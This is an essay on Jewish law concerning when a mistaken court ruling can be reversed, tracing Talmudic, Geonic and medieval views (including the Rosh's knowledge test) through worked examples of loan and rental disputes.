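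This seems to conflict with Bekhorot, where the decision of a judge who is not an expert stands. The notes to the Shulchan Arukh's chapter on unfit judges, on Sefaria, cite a Talmudic exchange that resolves this. Rabbi Abbahu said that everyone agrees a decision by two judges is invalid. Rabbi Abba objected that in Bekhorot the decision of just one judge stands. The answer was that the litigants there had accepted their judge. He still had to pay for his mistake because they had asked him to judge by the law of the Torah, and he had not done so.

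A litigant cannot have a ruling declared void merely because his judges were untrained, since three laymen can form a court for an ordinary loan. The sages disagreed about whether two were enough. According to Sefaria's notes on the number of judges, Samuel upheld the judgment of two laymen but called them "an arrogant court".

Acceptance can even qualify a judge whom the law would otherwise exclude. The Mishnah discusses litigants who agree to be judged by one party's father or by three cattle herders. Under the Shulchan Arukh, a litigant who agreed to this without a kinyan may change his mind until the verdict but not afterwards, unless a mistake has come to light. His acceptance was conditional on the judge making no mistake. If the judge did make one, the litigant may start again before a second court, with different pleas and more time to gather evidence.

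Isserles makes an exception for town-appointed judges. The notes explain that the litigants knew these men were not learned, and so agreed to follow even their mistaken decisions. Isserles also reports that most codifiers let a litigant withdraw even after the verdict if he accepted one unfit person in place of a whole court, unless he made a kinyan. That arrangement has two defects, since the judge is unfit and sits alone. Shabbetai ha-Kohen, a seventeenth-century commentator, cites many authorities who disagree.

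Yeshivat Har Etzion's *Validating Disqualified Witnesses and Judges* suggests that accepting an unfit judge works as private arbitration, in which the parties bind themselves to pay whatever he decides but do not make him a judge. This would explain why an ordinary acceptance does not cover his mistakes, because the obligation comes from the parties' agreement, and they asked for a decision according to law.

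### Settlements made to avoid an oath

The same reasoning about consent applies when a litigant settles because of a judge's mistake. Jewish courts sometimes require an oath when the evidence is incomplete. For example, a borrower who admits owing part of a debt may have to swear that he does not owe the rest. Many litigants would rather pay than swear, even if the oath would be true.

Maimonides considers a case in which a judge mistakenly orders a litigant to swear an oath he does not owe. To avoid swearing, the litigant compromises with his opponent and confirms the agreement by a kinyan, a formal act that makes his consent binding. He then learns that he never had to swear. The compromise is void because he agreed to pay, or to give up part of his claim, only to escape an obligation that did not exist. A kinyan cannot replace consent, and the Talmud records Rav Nahman's ruling that money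 must be returned if the parties made their kinyan in error.

This helps a litigant who regrets settling only if he settled because of the mistaken order. A borrower who pays sixty coins because he cannot remember how much he repaid has agreed to what he intended, whatever the judge got wrong. It may be hard to prove that the order was the reason if the litigant also wanted to save time or keep the peace with a neighbour.

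The litigant must also show that the judge was wrong to order the oath. Maimonides does not specify here what kind of mistake the judge made. If the sages had disputed who must swear and the judge had followed the less accepted view, the other party could argue that the order stood and the litigant really did owe the oath. Unlike a complaint about a new receipt, a complaint about a settlement can therefore depend on which kind of error the judge made.

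The notes on Sefaria treat an imposed compromise similarly. If the parties asked for a ruling under strict law and the judges gave them a compromise, this counts as an error, and the parties can withdraw even after a kinyan.

### Asking for the court's reasons

To show that a judge got the law wrong, a litigant must know how the judge understood the law, but courts do not usually have to explain their rulings. Din Online's *Reasoned Decisions* (2016) traces this basic rule to the Mishnah, where the leading judge announces who has won without giving reasons.

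The exception comes from a dispute about where to hold a trial. Rabbi Yohanan at first let a litigant insist on going to the place of Assembly, a higher court. Rabbi Elazar objected that a man claiming a hundred coins might have to spend another hundred to collect them. In Rav Safra's later report of Rabbi Yohanan's view, the case stays in the local court, but the litigant may ask the judges to write down why they ruled as they did. In Maimonides' version, the litigant explains that he is asking because the judges may have erred. The judges must write out their reasons for him and then collect what he owes.

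The Tosafists limited this right to litigants whom the court had compelled to appear. Ezekiel Landau, an eighteenth-century authority, counted any summons as compulsion, so a large share of defendants have the right. He thought a written record was especially necessary in his generation, "when mistakes occur frequently". Isserles required the court to write down only the parties' claims and its ruling, and Falk explained that a higher court can work out the basis for the ruling from these.

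Falk's explanation is less convincing where the parties dispute the facts. Suppose the record shows that a lender claimed a hundred coins and the borrower relied on the sabbatical year. The lender then said he had drawn up a document preserving the debt, and the court ordered payment. The judges may have believed the lender about the document, or they may have forgotten that the sabbatical year cancels debts. Only the second is a mistake of law, but the order to pay would be the same either way.

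By giving reasons, a judge can also show that two rulings only appear to conflict. Rav Papa upheld one partner's decision to divide their money without asking the other. When the second partner later divided their wine in the same way, Rav Papa ruled against him, and the man accused Rav Papa of unfairness. The rulings differed because coins are interchangeable but wine varies in quality, so someone dividing it alone can take the better share. Rav Papa agreed that a judge must explain himself in such a situation. The Shulchan Arukh cites an opinion that extends this duty to any judge who sees that a litigant suspects him of bias, and Falk adds that the suspicion must be reasonable.

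Authorities disagreed about which litigants deserve an explanation of the ruling. David ibn Zimra (the Radbaz) thought a court owed one to an unlearned litigant but not to a scholar who wanted to dispute the ruling. Moses Galante thought the scholar had the stronger claim because he wanted to understand the court's reasoning. Galante's view seems more useful for finding mistakes of law, since a scholar is better able to notice that the judge has missed a source. An unlearned litigant could still show a written explanation to someone who knows the law.

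A written record of a ruling is more reliable than memory. The Shulchan Arukh has a chapter on how long a court may rely on a judge's own word about which party he favoured. Sefaria's notes to that chapter suggest that the parties can sometimes repeat their pleas and receive the same verdict, but that this is doubtful if the judge used his discretion.

Israel's state rabbinical courts now commonly explain their rulings. Ben-Zion Uziel, a former Sephardi chief rabbi, urged them to do so because civil courts won public confidence by giving reasons. Private courts vary, and some have the parties waive any right to reasons. Din Online's court uses such a waiver, though it almost always gives reasons anyway. According to an authority it cites, the waiver does not apply where a litigant has good grounds to suspect the judges.

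### Sorting a complaint

Suppose Reuben sues Simeon to recover a loan of two hundred coins. Each chooses a judge, and the two judges choose a cloth merchant as the third. Simeon tells the court that he repaid eighty coins but has no receipt. A sabbatical year has ended since the loan. The court orders him to pay all two hundred.

A month later Simeon comes back with three complaints. The merchant knew no law, Simeon's brother has returned from abroad with a receipt for eighty coins, and the sabbatical year had cancelled the debt.

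1. Did the judges have authority over the parties? They did, because three laymen can try a loan and both men took part in choosing the court. If the merchant had sat alone and Simeon had never accepted him, Simeon could take the whole dispute to a proper court without discussing the law.
2. Does the complaint rest on evidence that the court did not have? The receipt was overseas with Simeon's brother, so Simeon's statement that he had none does not count against him. The court must reconsider the eighty coins even if it made no mistake of law. It would refuse if he had said that no receipt existed anywhere, or had given up later evidence by a kinyan.
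3. Did Simeon lose the money through a ruling or a settlement? He lost it through a ruling. If he had instead agreed to pay a hundred and twenty coins to avoid an oath, he would have to show that he did not owe the oath and that he settled only to escape it.
4. What did the court think the law was? Simeon asks for written reasons. If the judges reply that Reuben showed them a document preserving the debt, and Simeon thinks it is a forgery, he needs evidence. If they reply that a borrower must always repay a loan, however many sabbatical years have passed, he has a complaint about the law and needs a source that contradicts them.

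## Finding an explicit source: from the Mishnah to the Geonim and the Rosh's test

Simeon, whose court made him repay a loan after a sabbatical year, can cite a line of the Mishnah against the ruling. Other litigants may have only a saying by a third-century sage, a letter by a tenth-century Gaon, or a responsum by a living scholar. Any of these texts shows that a learned person disagreed with the judge. Whether it also voids the ruling depends on how far explicit law extends beyond the Mishnah.

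### Ravina's questions to Rav Ashi

Ravina first asked Rav Ashi, a leading Babylonian sage active around 400, whether a court also reverses a ruling that contradicts Rabbi Hiyya or Rabbi Oshaya. Tradition credits those two with editing the Tosefta, a collection of early teachings that has less authority than the Mishnah. Rav Ashi said it does. Ravina then asked about Rav and Samuel, whose rulings carry less weight than the Tosefta, and received the same answer. Finally, he asked about a law that he and Rav Ashi had stated themselves. Rav Ashi's reply in the English *Babylonian Talmud*, "Are we then reed cutters in the bog?", implies that their own law counts too.

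He meant that the two of them were scholars, not ignorant labourers. Each of Ravina's questions concerns a less authoritative source than the one before, so by the end "a matter of Mishnah" covers much more than the Mishnah. A judge of Rav Ashi's time could make an explicit-law error by contradicting a living scholar. David, in *Error and Tolerance*, calls this attitude "self-canonization". The sages regarded their own teaching as authoritative in itself, whereas a commentator's authority comes from the text he explains.

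Rav Ashi did not say where the category ends. It may end with him and Ravina, because a saying in tractate Bava Metzia calls them the end of *hora'ah*, or authoritative instruction, and tradition credits them with arranging the Talmud. Maimonides' code is consistent with this, since it counts as explicit law whatever the sages of any Talmudic generation settled. But Rav Ashi's reply can also be read as a general standard. He claimed only that he and Ravina were competent, and a Gaon in the year 900 or a rabbi in Toledo in 1310 could have claimed the same of himself.

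A source can also be explicit about the outcome of a case even when it leaves the underlying question open. Some Talmudic discussions end with the word *teiku*, which marks an unresolved question. In money cases, the settled rule for such questions is that the claimant must bring proof, and whoever holds the property keeps it. The notes to the Shulchan Arukh on Sefaria cite *Nimmukei Yosef*, a medieval commentary, for the view that a judge who makes the holder give up the property has overlooked explicit law.

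Sherira Gaon, who headed the academy of Pumbedita in the tenth century, drew the boundary differently, by distinguishing "roots" from "branches". In David's interpretation, a root is a rule whose range of similar cases was fixed in advance, so a judge who misses one of those cases makes an intolerable error. The range of a branch was never fixed, so a mistaken comparison is tolerable. Suppose a judge knows that the sabbatical year cancels loans of coins but enforces a loan of wheat. His error is intolerable if the rule already included wheat, but tolerable if someone still had to work out whether the two loans were alike. On this view, the age of a source matters less than whether it already covers the case, though two scholars could easily disagree about what it covers.

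### Three views of Geonic rulings

By the twelfth century, the Geonim had left a large body of responsa, many of which gave brief, definite answers to questions the Talmud had not settled. Three scholars disagreed about what happens when a judge contradicts one of these answers. The Rosh quotes them in order, and Michael Abraham, a contemporary Israeli rabbi who lectures on the theory of Jewish law, goes through the passage line by line in *Authority and Change in Halakha, Lesson 8*.

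The earliest of the three is an unnamed great scholar of the generation before Zerahiah ha-Levi, who is known as Ba'al ha-Maor after his book. Zerahiah had heard that this scholar taught that weighing errors no longer happen. The Talmud or the Geonim after it had decided every law, the scholar reasoned, so any mistaken ruling now contradicted a decided law. The historian Israel Ta-Shma, whom David cites, identifies this scholar as Joseph ibn Migash (1077 to 1141), head of the academy at Lucena in Spain.

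This argument assumes that the existing literature answers every question and that a Geonic answer counts as much as a Talmudic one. If both are true, a court must reverse every ruling it finds mistaken, and the rule that some mistaken rulings stand never applies. The first assumption is harder to believe because, as Abraham observes, Jewish law became far more detailed after the Geonim, which suggests that they had left a good deal undecided.

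Zerahiah denied that the Geonim have the same standing as the Talmud. For him, a judge makes an explicit-law error only if the Mishnah or Talmud proves him wrong explicitly and without doubt. A good argument from a Talmudic passage is not enough. Few arguments meet that standard because, as Nahmanides wrote, proofs in Jewish law are not conclusive the way proofs in mathematics and astronomy are. A scholar can reasonably remain unconvinced by another's strong proof.

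Zerahiah still gave the Geonim considerable weight. When they decided a point by their own judgement rather than from a clear Talmudic law, he treated their decision as prevailing practice. A judge who contradicts it makes a weighing error, so his ruling stands.

However, as Abraham points out in *Autonomy*, a second series of lectures, it is not always clear whether a Gaon gave the answer he judged fairest or the one he thought the Talmud meant. If he interpreted the Talmud correctly, a judge who contradicts him also contradicts the Talmud. Zerahiah's standard mostly avoids this problem, because a passage that needs a Gaon to interpret it is seldom explicit beyond doubt.

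Abraham ben David of Posquières, known as Ra'avad, wrote critical notes on Zerahiah's book and defended the unnamed scholar. He held that a judge has made an explicit-law error if he contradicted the Geonim because he had not heard their ruling, and would certainly have changed his mind if he had. Ra'avad was close to holding the same about a judge who knew the Geonic ruling but rejected it because of his own reasoning. He wrote that "we have no permission" to dispute a Gaon by interpreting a matter differently, with one rare exception.

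Abraham translates the exception as "a well-known difficulty" with the Gaon's ruling, while Washofsky, in *Taking Precedent Seriously*, translates it as "a well-known halakhic controversy". On Washofsky's version, a judge could depart from a Gaon wherever authorities already disagreed, which would be often. Abraham's version fits better with Ra'avad's next remark, that no such case can be found.

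The position is surprising, because Ra'avad made his name by departing from Geonic readings of the Talmud. Haym Soloveitchik, a historian whom Washofsky cites, suggests that Ra'avad was describing how scholars behaved and meant only that they almost never discarded a Geonic view. Washofsky thinks this does not fully reconcile the note with Ra'avad's career. *Taking Precedent Seriously* describes relations between Ra'avad and Zerahiah, both Provençal scholars, as icy, and suggests that Ra'avad attacked Zerahiah wherever he could, even from positions he would not have followed himself. If so, the note is poor evidence of how Ra'avad would have decided a real case. Later authorities still had to deal with the note.

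Menahem ha-Meiri, a later Provençal commentator, sided with Zerahiah and denied that a matter decided by the Geonim counts as explicit law. His opinion carries some extra weight because he was disagreeing with Ra'avad, who, according to *Taking Precedent Seriously*, generally influenced him strongly.

### What the Rosh wrote

The Rosh grew up in Germany, studied under Meir of Rothenburg, and arrived in Spain in 1305. Judges there relied on Maimonides' code, which gives rulings without sources or arguments, and *Taking Precedent Seriously* reports that the Rosh had serious reservations about this practice. In one responsum he warned that people who quote the code without checking its Talmudic source are likely to misapply it. In another he criticized Maimonides for writing like a prophet.

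In his commentary on Sanhedrin (4:6), the Rosh first considers a judge who did not know the relevant Geonic ruling. If the judge learns of it and it seems right to him, he has made an explicit-law error and retracts his decision. This agrees with the first part of Ra'avad's note. The Rosh then extends the rule to the scholars of every later generation, who "are not reed cutters" either. He cites Rav Ashi's reply as his authority, treating it as a standard that any competent scholar can meet. A judge who overlooked a living colleague's opinion and now finds it correct must judge the case again.

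The Rosh therefore considers the judge's knowledge as well as the source. Under this knowledge test, a ruling that contradicts a post-Talmudic authority is void if the judge would have ruled differently had he known of that authority.

If the judge hears the Geonic ruling and it does not seem right to him, however, he may overrule even the Geonim, provided he supports his view with proofs his contemporaries accept. The Rosh quotes the saying that Jephthah in his generation is like Samuel in his generation. Jephthah was a military leader of no great learning and Samuel was a major prophet, but people in each period had to take their disputes to the judge they had.

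The Rosh also argues that later Amoraim sometimes disagreed with earlier ones, and nobody regarded this as an error. He adds that the law generally follows the later authority, who knew his predecessors' reasoning as well as his own and could weigh one against the other.

This freedom applies only to matters that Rav Ashi and Ravina's Talmud leaves unclear, where the Rosh writes that a person may "overturn and build". A judge who contradicts what the Talmud makes clear has made an explicit-law error, whether or not he finds the passage convincing.

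The Rosh thus separates what a judge should know from what he must obey. A judge must know and obey the Talmud. He should also know the later literature, but he does not have to obey it. If a later source contradicts his ruling, the ruling is void only if he agrees with the source. The unnamed scholar and Ra'avad had treated the Geonim as authorities a judge must obey, or nearly so. The Rosh accepted their result for the ignorant judge, but not their reason.

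In his commentary on Maimonides' code, Joseph Karo explained why the Talmud has this special status. He noticed that later Amoraim disagreed with earlier ones but never simply overruled the sages of the Mishnah. He wrote that once the Mishnah was complete, later generations agreed not to dispute it, and that they did the same when the Talmud was complete. On this account, the Talmud binds judges because the community adopted it, whether or not they believe it is free of mistakes.

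The limit is less exact than the Rosh's wording suggests, because parts of the Talmud are later than Rav Ashi. Joshua Waxman gives several examples in his Jewish Link column *Arguing With the Gemara*. In tractate Rosh Hashanah, the anonymous editors cite a report by Rav Ashi as evidence, which suggests that they worked a generation or two after him. Medieval commentators noted that Yehudai Gaon had added a long analysis to a passage in Bava Metzia, and Rabbi Schachter, whose lectures prompted the column, says that one may disagree with it. A judge who contradicts such an addition could argue that he has contradicted only a Gaon.

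Not everyone accepted the Talmud's stated conclusions as final. A passage in tractate Beitzah concludes that on a festival a person may roast meat on a dry bamboo branch but not on a moist one. Rashi permitted both, because he thought the conclusion came from students of Rav and followed a view that the law elsewhere rejects. The Rosh objected that Rav Ashi would not have recorded a conclusion that was not the law. His objection follows from his general position that the Talmud marks the limit of a judge's freedom, which it can do only if its conclusions reliably state the law.

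### When the authorities disagree

When the litigant's source is one of two conflicting opinions, the Rosh says that the judge may not simply choose whichever authority he likes. That would be "a false judgment", even if the authority he picks is a great one. A judge who is learned and able to reason may decide between the opinions with clear proofs, and he may reject even an undisputed opinion in the same way. If he cannot do this, he must treat the law as doubtful and may not take money from the person who holds it.

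The blog Daas Torah (2010) translates a passage from *Kuntres ha-Sefekot*, a treatise on cases of doubt, that limits this demand to disputes after the Talmud. According to the treatise, nobody could decisively refute a Tanna or an Amora, because divine inspiration was present in their words, so a judge choosing between two of them has to rely on what makes sense to him. A judge therefore needs stronger arguments to choose between two medieval rabbis than between two sages of the Talmud, even though the sages have greater authority.

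Sometimes a judge learns only after ruling that the Geonim disagreed about the point. If the judge cannot settle the dispute himself, the Rosh looks at which view is accepted, rather than at what the judge would have done. If the judge ruled against the accepted view, he has made a weighing error. If there is no way to tell which view is accepted, he has made no error, and his ruling stands.

### One case and four judges

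Miriam rents a stall from Dan for a thirty-day fair and pays sixty coins in advance. The governor closes the fair after twenty days, and she sues Dan for twenty coins. Suppose that nothing in the Talmud settles the question, but a Gaon once ruled that an owner must return the rent for lost days. The judge rules that Dan may keep the money.

**The judge did not know the Gaon's ruling and would have followed it.** Miriam brings him the responsum. He reads it, finds it right, and says he would have decided for her if he had seen it earlier. The Rosh treats the judge's decision as void. The court judges the case again, and Dan returns the twenty coins.

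**He did not know it and would not have followed it.** He reads the responsum and tells Miriam that the Gaon misunderstood a Talmudic passage about hired property. His colleagues examine his proofs and accept them, so his ruling stands and he has made no error, although he did not know the literature when he ruled. If they had rejected his proofs, he would be no better off than a judge who had known the responsum all along and had no answer to it.

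**The judge knew the responsum and had proofs against it.** He explained why he disagreed and persuaded his contemporaries, so Miriam has no claim against Dan, or against the judge for a mistaken ruling. If she then finds a passage of the Talmud that clearly supports her, the court must reverse the decision despite the judge's proofs.

**The judge knew the responsum and had no proofs against it.** He ignored it because he disliked it. The Rosh does not permit this, but he does not say what happens to the ruling. If other judges follow the Gaon, it looks most like a weighing error. If another authority had disagreed with the Gaon and the judge could not choose between them, he should have left the money where it was. Dan was holding the coins, so the order would have been the same. If Miriam had still owed the last twenty coins, the same uncertainty would have favoured her.

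The earlier authorities would have treated these judges differently:

| The judge | Zerahiah | Ra'avad | The Rosh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not know the Gaon's ruling and now accepts it | Weighing error | Explicit-law error | Explicit-law error |
| Did not know it and rejects it with accepted proofs | Weighing error | Probably an explicit-law error | No error |
| Knew it and had accepted proofs | Disputed | Probably an explicit-law error | No error |
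| Knew it and had no proofs | Disputed | Probably an explicit-law error | Not permitted; no stated consequence |

Ra'avad's answers are only probable where the judge disagrees with the Gaon, because he said he was "close to" this view. He also made an exception for the well-known difficulty. Zerahiah's position on a judge who deliberately departs from a Geonic ruling is disputed. Abraham reads him as forbidding this and calling it a weighing error, while Washofsky thinks he was discussing only judges who did not know the ruling.

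Miriam does best under the Rosh's test if her judge did not know of the responsum and is willing to admit it. If deliberately ignoring the responsum counts only as a weighing error, a ruling by a judge who did so is harder to overturn than the honest mistake of a judge who had never seen it. This result is strange if reversal is meant to discourage bad judging, but it makes more sense if reversal is meant to correct decisions that the judge himself no longer believes in.

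### Why ignorance should make a ruling void

Abraham gives two explanations of the Rosh's rule. In *Authority and Change in Halakha*, he describes the error as negligence, because the opinion was already in writing and a judge is supposed to know what scholars have written. A judge who merely failed to think an argument through would have made a weighing error, even if he later admitted he was wrong.

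In *Autonomy*, Abraham compares the ruling to a sale that one party made by mistake. The judge lacked information that would have changed his decision, so the decision was defective from the beginning. This is true even if the judge was not careless and the scholar whose opinion he missed had no authority over him.

The comparison with a mistaken sale fits the text better. If negligence were enough, the judge who had never read the responsum but disagreed with it would also have made an explicit-law error, since he was just as careless as the judge who agreed with it. But the Rosh finds no error in his case. It also seems harsh to call a judge in Toledo negligent for not having seen a letter written in Mainz the month before.

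But if a ruling is reversed because the judge lacked information, it is harder to explain why only written sources count. A colleague's unpublished argument can change a judge's mind as completely as a responsum. If any new argument could void a ruling, few rulings would be secure, and the winner could again object that the judge had merely changed his mind. The Rosh limits reversal to cases in which the judge missed a source that can be shown to the winner.

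The Rosh gives a different reason for reversal in the preceding paragraph of his commentary, writing that a ruling against explicit law does not deserve to survive. His son Jacob, in the code called the *Tur*, says there is no ruling at all when the mistake concerns something so obvious. Both remarks, quoted in *Taking Precedent Seriously*, are persuasive about the Mishnah, which any judge should have studied. But they do not explain why a living scholar's little-known opinion should have the same effect, since such an opinion is not obvious.

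The knowledge test also risks covering weighing errors. Maimonides describes a judge who makes a weighing error as someone who "does not know" that the general tendency is to rule the other way. *Taking Precedent Seriously* reasonably concludes that he would have followed the tendency had he known of it. On the Rosh's test, that seems to make his ruling void.

The Rosh's comments on disputes that come to light later may provide an answer. A judge who reads the Gaon's responsum and finds it right has changed his mind about the law of rented stalls. If he learns only that most judges follow the Gaon, he may still think they are wrong. This distinction is workable when the judge has a view of his own. It is much less clear for a judge who generally follows the majority, since learning that most judges disagree gives him a reason to think he was mistaken.

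### Relying on the judge's word

The knowledge test depends on what a judge would have done if he had known something he didn't, and usually only he can say. Neither Miriam nor Dan can prove whether the judge would have followed the Gaon.

The judge's answer may be unreliable. If he is proud, he may insist that the responsum would not have changed his mind. If he fears having to compensate Miriam for a weighing error, he has an incentive to say he would have yielded, because Dan would then return the coins. Even an honest judge may struggle to reconstruct his earlier thinking once he has read a persuasive text.

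Nobody can question a judge who has died. Rava addressed a similar problem when he told two of his students to bring him any of his written verdicts they found objectionable before tearing it up, so that he could either explain it or retract. After his death, they were not to tear it up, since he might have had an explanation, or base new law on it, because a judge must follow what his own eyes see. If a court applied the same caution to the knowledge test, a ruling that the judge would gladly have withdrawn could become permanent when he died.

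The Rosh does not let a judge defend a ruling that contradicts a clear passage of the Talmud, even as his own opinion. If the judge wants to reject a later authority, he needs proofs that other scholars of his time accept. If he lacks the learning to bring such proofs, he must treat a disputed law as doubtful and leave the money with its holder.

These limits restrain judges who refuse to yield, but they do much less to restrain a judge who yields too easily. After losing, Miriam could search for any scholar who had ever taken her side and keep bringing responsa to the court until one persuaded the judge. Dan would keep his victory only as long as the judge remained confident in the ruling. But the Rosh requires that the source "seem right" to the judge, which suggests that he must agree with its reasoning and not merely feel embarrassed that a famous rabbi disagreed. The source must presumably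 also have existed when he ruled, since a judge cannot overlook an opinion that nobody has yet given. If both conditions are met, he can take back his ruling without persuading anyone else.

A court could apply the proof requirement in both directions and ask the judge's contemporaries whether the newly found source is convincing. That would give Dan some protection and make the outcome depend less on the judge's personality. It would also change the test, which would then depend mostly on what competent judges think of the source rather than on what this particular judge thinks.

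### The judge's autonomy

Abraham accepts this dependence on the individual judge because he thinks the Rosh was protecting judicial autonomy. In his reading, a qualified judge has a duty to follow his own conclusion, even when a scholar he considers wiser disagrees. The judge who withdraws his ruling after reading the responsum is also following his own conclusion, since the Gaon cannot compel him.

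His main evidence is the saying about Jephthah and Samuel. Jephthah was plainly the lesser man, so the saying must mean that a later judge has authority in his own time despite being less wise than his predecessors. Abraham contrasts such a judge with a pilot who has lost his sense of direction and must trust the instruments, because only a safe landing matters. If only a correct answer mattered in court, a judge would likewise defer to the greater authority whenever they disagreed. Abraham concludes that the judge's independent decision has value apart from the likelihood that it is correct.

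This affects who counts as qualified to dissent. Abraham does not think a judge must equal the scholars he disagrees with. He cites Rabbi Zusha, a Hasidic master who said that heaven would not ask him why he had not been Moses, but why he had not been Zusha. A judge is ready when he has studied enough to have a settled position that he would still hold after hearing the arguments against it. A student who changes his mind whenever he meets someone cleverer is not yet ready.

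The Rosh's argument only partly supports this reading. He says the law follows later authorities because they knew the earlier reasoning as well as their own and so reached the heart of the matter. This argument is about who is more likely to be right. His demand for proofs that contemporaries accept also suggests a concern with correctness, since a judge's independence would not need his colleagues' approval if it were valuable in itself. Washofsky also regards the Rosh as a champion of judicial freedom, but bases that freedom on the judge's duty to decide correctly from the Talmudic sources. According to *Taking Precedent Seriously*, the Rosh's test of a correct decision is whether it agrees with those sources, not with earlier rulings.

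The two readings differ when a judge believes he is right but admits that the Gaon was much the better scholar. Abraham would have him follow his own conclusion. If the aim is the correct answer, the judge has some reason to distrust himself, and his colleagues' opinion of his proofs matters more. A person may reasonably risk following his own judgement about what he himself should eat or do on the Sabbath, but a judge who does so in this lawsuit risks costing Miriam twenty coins. That makes the Rosh's demand for proofs easier to justify than an unrestricted right to dissent.

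## Recognising an error in weighing opinions, and whether it survives the law codes

A litigant who finds no explicit source against a ruling may still be able to show that the judge followed the wrong side of an open dispute. Rav Papa, a Babylonian sage of the fourth century, explained what this requires when he defined a weighing error (*ta'ut be-shikul ha-da'at*). His definition in the *Babylonian Talmud* has four parts:

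1. Two sages of the Mishnah, or two sages of the Gemara, disagree.
2. Nobody has stated that the law follows either of them.
3. The judge rules as one of them held.
4. Prevailing practice (*sugya de-alma*) follows the other.

It can be hard to tell whether a dispute has been decided. Haim Shapira's Hebrew study *Shikul ha-Da'at* (2022) examines a case from the Palestinian Talmud that depended on whether a dispute between Rabbi Tarfon and Rabbi Akiva had been decided. The two had disagreed about who should receive a dead man's property that other people held as a deposit or a loan. His widow claimed the payment due under her marriage contract, a creditor claimed his debt, and the heirs claimed their inheritance. Rabbi Tarfon gave the property to the weakest claimant. Rabbi Akiva replied that judges do not show pity in judgment, and gave it to the heirs because they alone could collect without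 swearing an oath.

A local court later awarded such property to a poor widow. Rabbi Shimon ben Lakish, a third-century sage, thought the court had ruled wrongly, so he brought servants of the patriarch Judah Nesi'ah to take the property from her and return it to the heirs. His colleague Rabbi Yohanan said Rabbi Shimon had not acted well.

The sages had a maxim that the law follows Rabbi Akiva against any single colleague. In the Babylonian Talmud's account of the quarrel, Rabbi Shimon took this maxim as law, which would mean that the sages had already decided between Rabbi Tarfon and Rabbi Akiva and that the local court had contradicted explicit law. Rabbi Yohanan took it as a description of how judges lean, which would leave the dispute open and mean that the court had only gone against a tendency.

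### What prevailing practice means

Rav Papa's phrase for prevailing practice survives in two versions. The manuscripts have *sugya de-alma*, "the way of the world", which is also the wording Alfasi, Rashi and Maimonides knew. Rashi took it to mean what most judges do. The standard printed Talmud has *sugya de-shema'ta*, "the course of the discussion", which refers to how the Talmud itself treats the two opinions.

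Meir Abulafia, a medieval Spanish commentator whom Shapira cites, described how a Talmudic discussion can favour one sage, either by raising objections to his statement and answering them or by stating other laws that follow his view. Sefaria's English version combines the two readings by translating the printed wording and then explaining that most judges follow the opposing opinion.

A litigant who relies on judicial practice must find out how courts rule, which may differ between Cairo and Barcelona or change within a generation. If he relies on the Talmudic discussion, he needs only the text, which is the same in both cities. But his complaint is then hard to distinguish from a claim that the judge contradicted explicit law, because either way he accuses the judge of missing something in the Talmud.

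Shapira prefers the manuscripts' wording. He considers Abulafia's explanation secondary because it assumes that the judge had an edited discussion in front of him. This is a strong argument about what Rav Papa meant, since he taught before the Talmud took its final form, but it matters less for later judges, who had the edited text. David's *Error and Tolerance* mentions the spirit of the discussion and widespread habit as principles that guide a judge where nobody has ruled explicitly.

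Authorities also differ over how widespread a practice must be. Rashi refers to most judges, while Maimonides refers in his code to a practice that has spread throughout the world, wording that Shapira considers exaggerated. Suppose judges in Egypt follow one sage and judges in Spain follow the other. Neither group makes a weighing error under Maimonides' wording, because there is no universal practice. A judge who follows the less popular sage might be mistaken under Rashi's wording, even if everyone in his city rules as he does.

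### The judge who knew the practice

Maimonides' condition that the judge "does not know" how others generally rule is not clearly part of Rav Papa's definition. In the printed text, the judge "happened" to follow one of the two sages, which suggests an accident. In the manuscript that Shapira uses, the judge "went and did" as that sage held, which he could have done deliberately.

The condition matters when a judge knows the practice and thinks it is wrong. On a strict reading of Maimonides' code, he has not made a weighing error. Hanina Ben Menahem, whose account of judicial error emphasises the judge's standing, went further in an earlier book, arguing that even an explicit-law error consists in not knowing the law. On this view, a judge who knows the settled rule and chooses to depart from it has made no error, so the court has nothing to reverse.

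Shapira rejects this. The Mishnah in Bekhorot identifies a mistake by its result, such as charging an innocent party, whatever the judge knew. Rabbi Shimon ben Lakish likewise took the property from the widow without asking whether the local court knew the maxim about Rabbi Akiva. Shapira knows of no Talmudic case in which a mistake of law means ignorance of the law. He accepts that the Rosh made the judge's knowledge decisive for authorities after the Talmud, but sees this as a sign of those authorities' lower standing.

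His argument is convincing for settled law. If Ben Menahem were right, a careless judge's ruling would be void while a defiant judge's ruling stood. But prevailing practice has less authority than settled law, so a judge may have more freedom to reject it knowingly. The widow's case does not settle this, because Rabbi Shimon treated the maxim as law.

### When there is no practice to break

Rav Papa introduced his definition with "for example", so other situations might count as weighing errors. Asher Gulak, a twentieth-century historian of Jewish law, thought the category included every decision based on reasoning, such as an assessment of the evidence. In his view, a better argument could show that the judge was wrong.

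Most medieval authorities read Rav Papa's words more strictly, at least in requiring a practice. Menahem ha-Meiri counted a dispute between two sages as only one kind of open question, and included questions that the Talmud never mentions. But he held that a judge has made no error if no practice has spread and the Talmud contains no clear proof. Nissim of Gerona, a fourteenth-century Spanish authority, wrote that a judge who follows either sage in such a case has acted validly.

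The Rosh applied this to a case in which Rabbi Ishmael son of Rabbi Yose held a party liable and Rabbi Hiyya thought he was wrong. According to the Rosh, this was not an error in weighing opinions because no earlier sages had disputed the point. Rabbi Hiyya could only set his own reasoning against Rabbi Ishmael's, which did not prove a mistake.

Shapira sides with the medieval authorities against Gulak. He observes that if an argument were enough to prove a weighing error, Rav Papa would have had no reason to describe such a specific situation. The strict reading also protects the winning party from a judge who merely changes his mind, because the loser must point to a practice that existed independently of either man's opinion.

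However, Rav Papa's definition does not easily fit the story the Talmud uses to test Rav Sheshet's distinction. Rabbi Tarfon's ruling on the cow would be a weighing error only if sages disagreed about animals without a womb and judges usually permitted them. Nothing in the story suggests either. Shapira concludes that the definition is later than the category. Rav Sheshet, who lived two generations before Rav Papa, probably thought that a weighing error could be recognised even where judges had no established practice.

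### Why a respectable view can be a mistake

A judge who makes a weighing error has followed a sage whom nobody refuted. The same ruling would have been correct in a place where most judges agreed with that sage, so it is not obvious why the judge was wrong.

Washofsky, in *Taking Precedent Seriously* (in the volume *Re-examining progressive halakhah*), bases his answer on the litigants' reasonable expectation, which the judge shares, that the judge will decide as most judges in their community would. A trader who lends money on terms that every local court enforces has a fair complaint if one judge refuses, even if an ancient sage would have agreed with that judge.

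The Talmud gives some support for this when it makes an accepted judge pay because the parties asked him for the law of the Torah. His duty to them depends partly on what they asked him to do. In the Palestinian Talmud, parties could ask for something else. Two men once came before Rabbi Yose ben Halafta on condition that he judge them by the law of the Torah. He said he did not know how, called on God to punish them, and told them to accept whatever he said.

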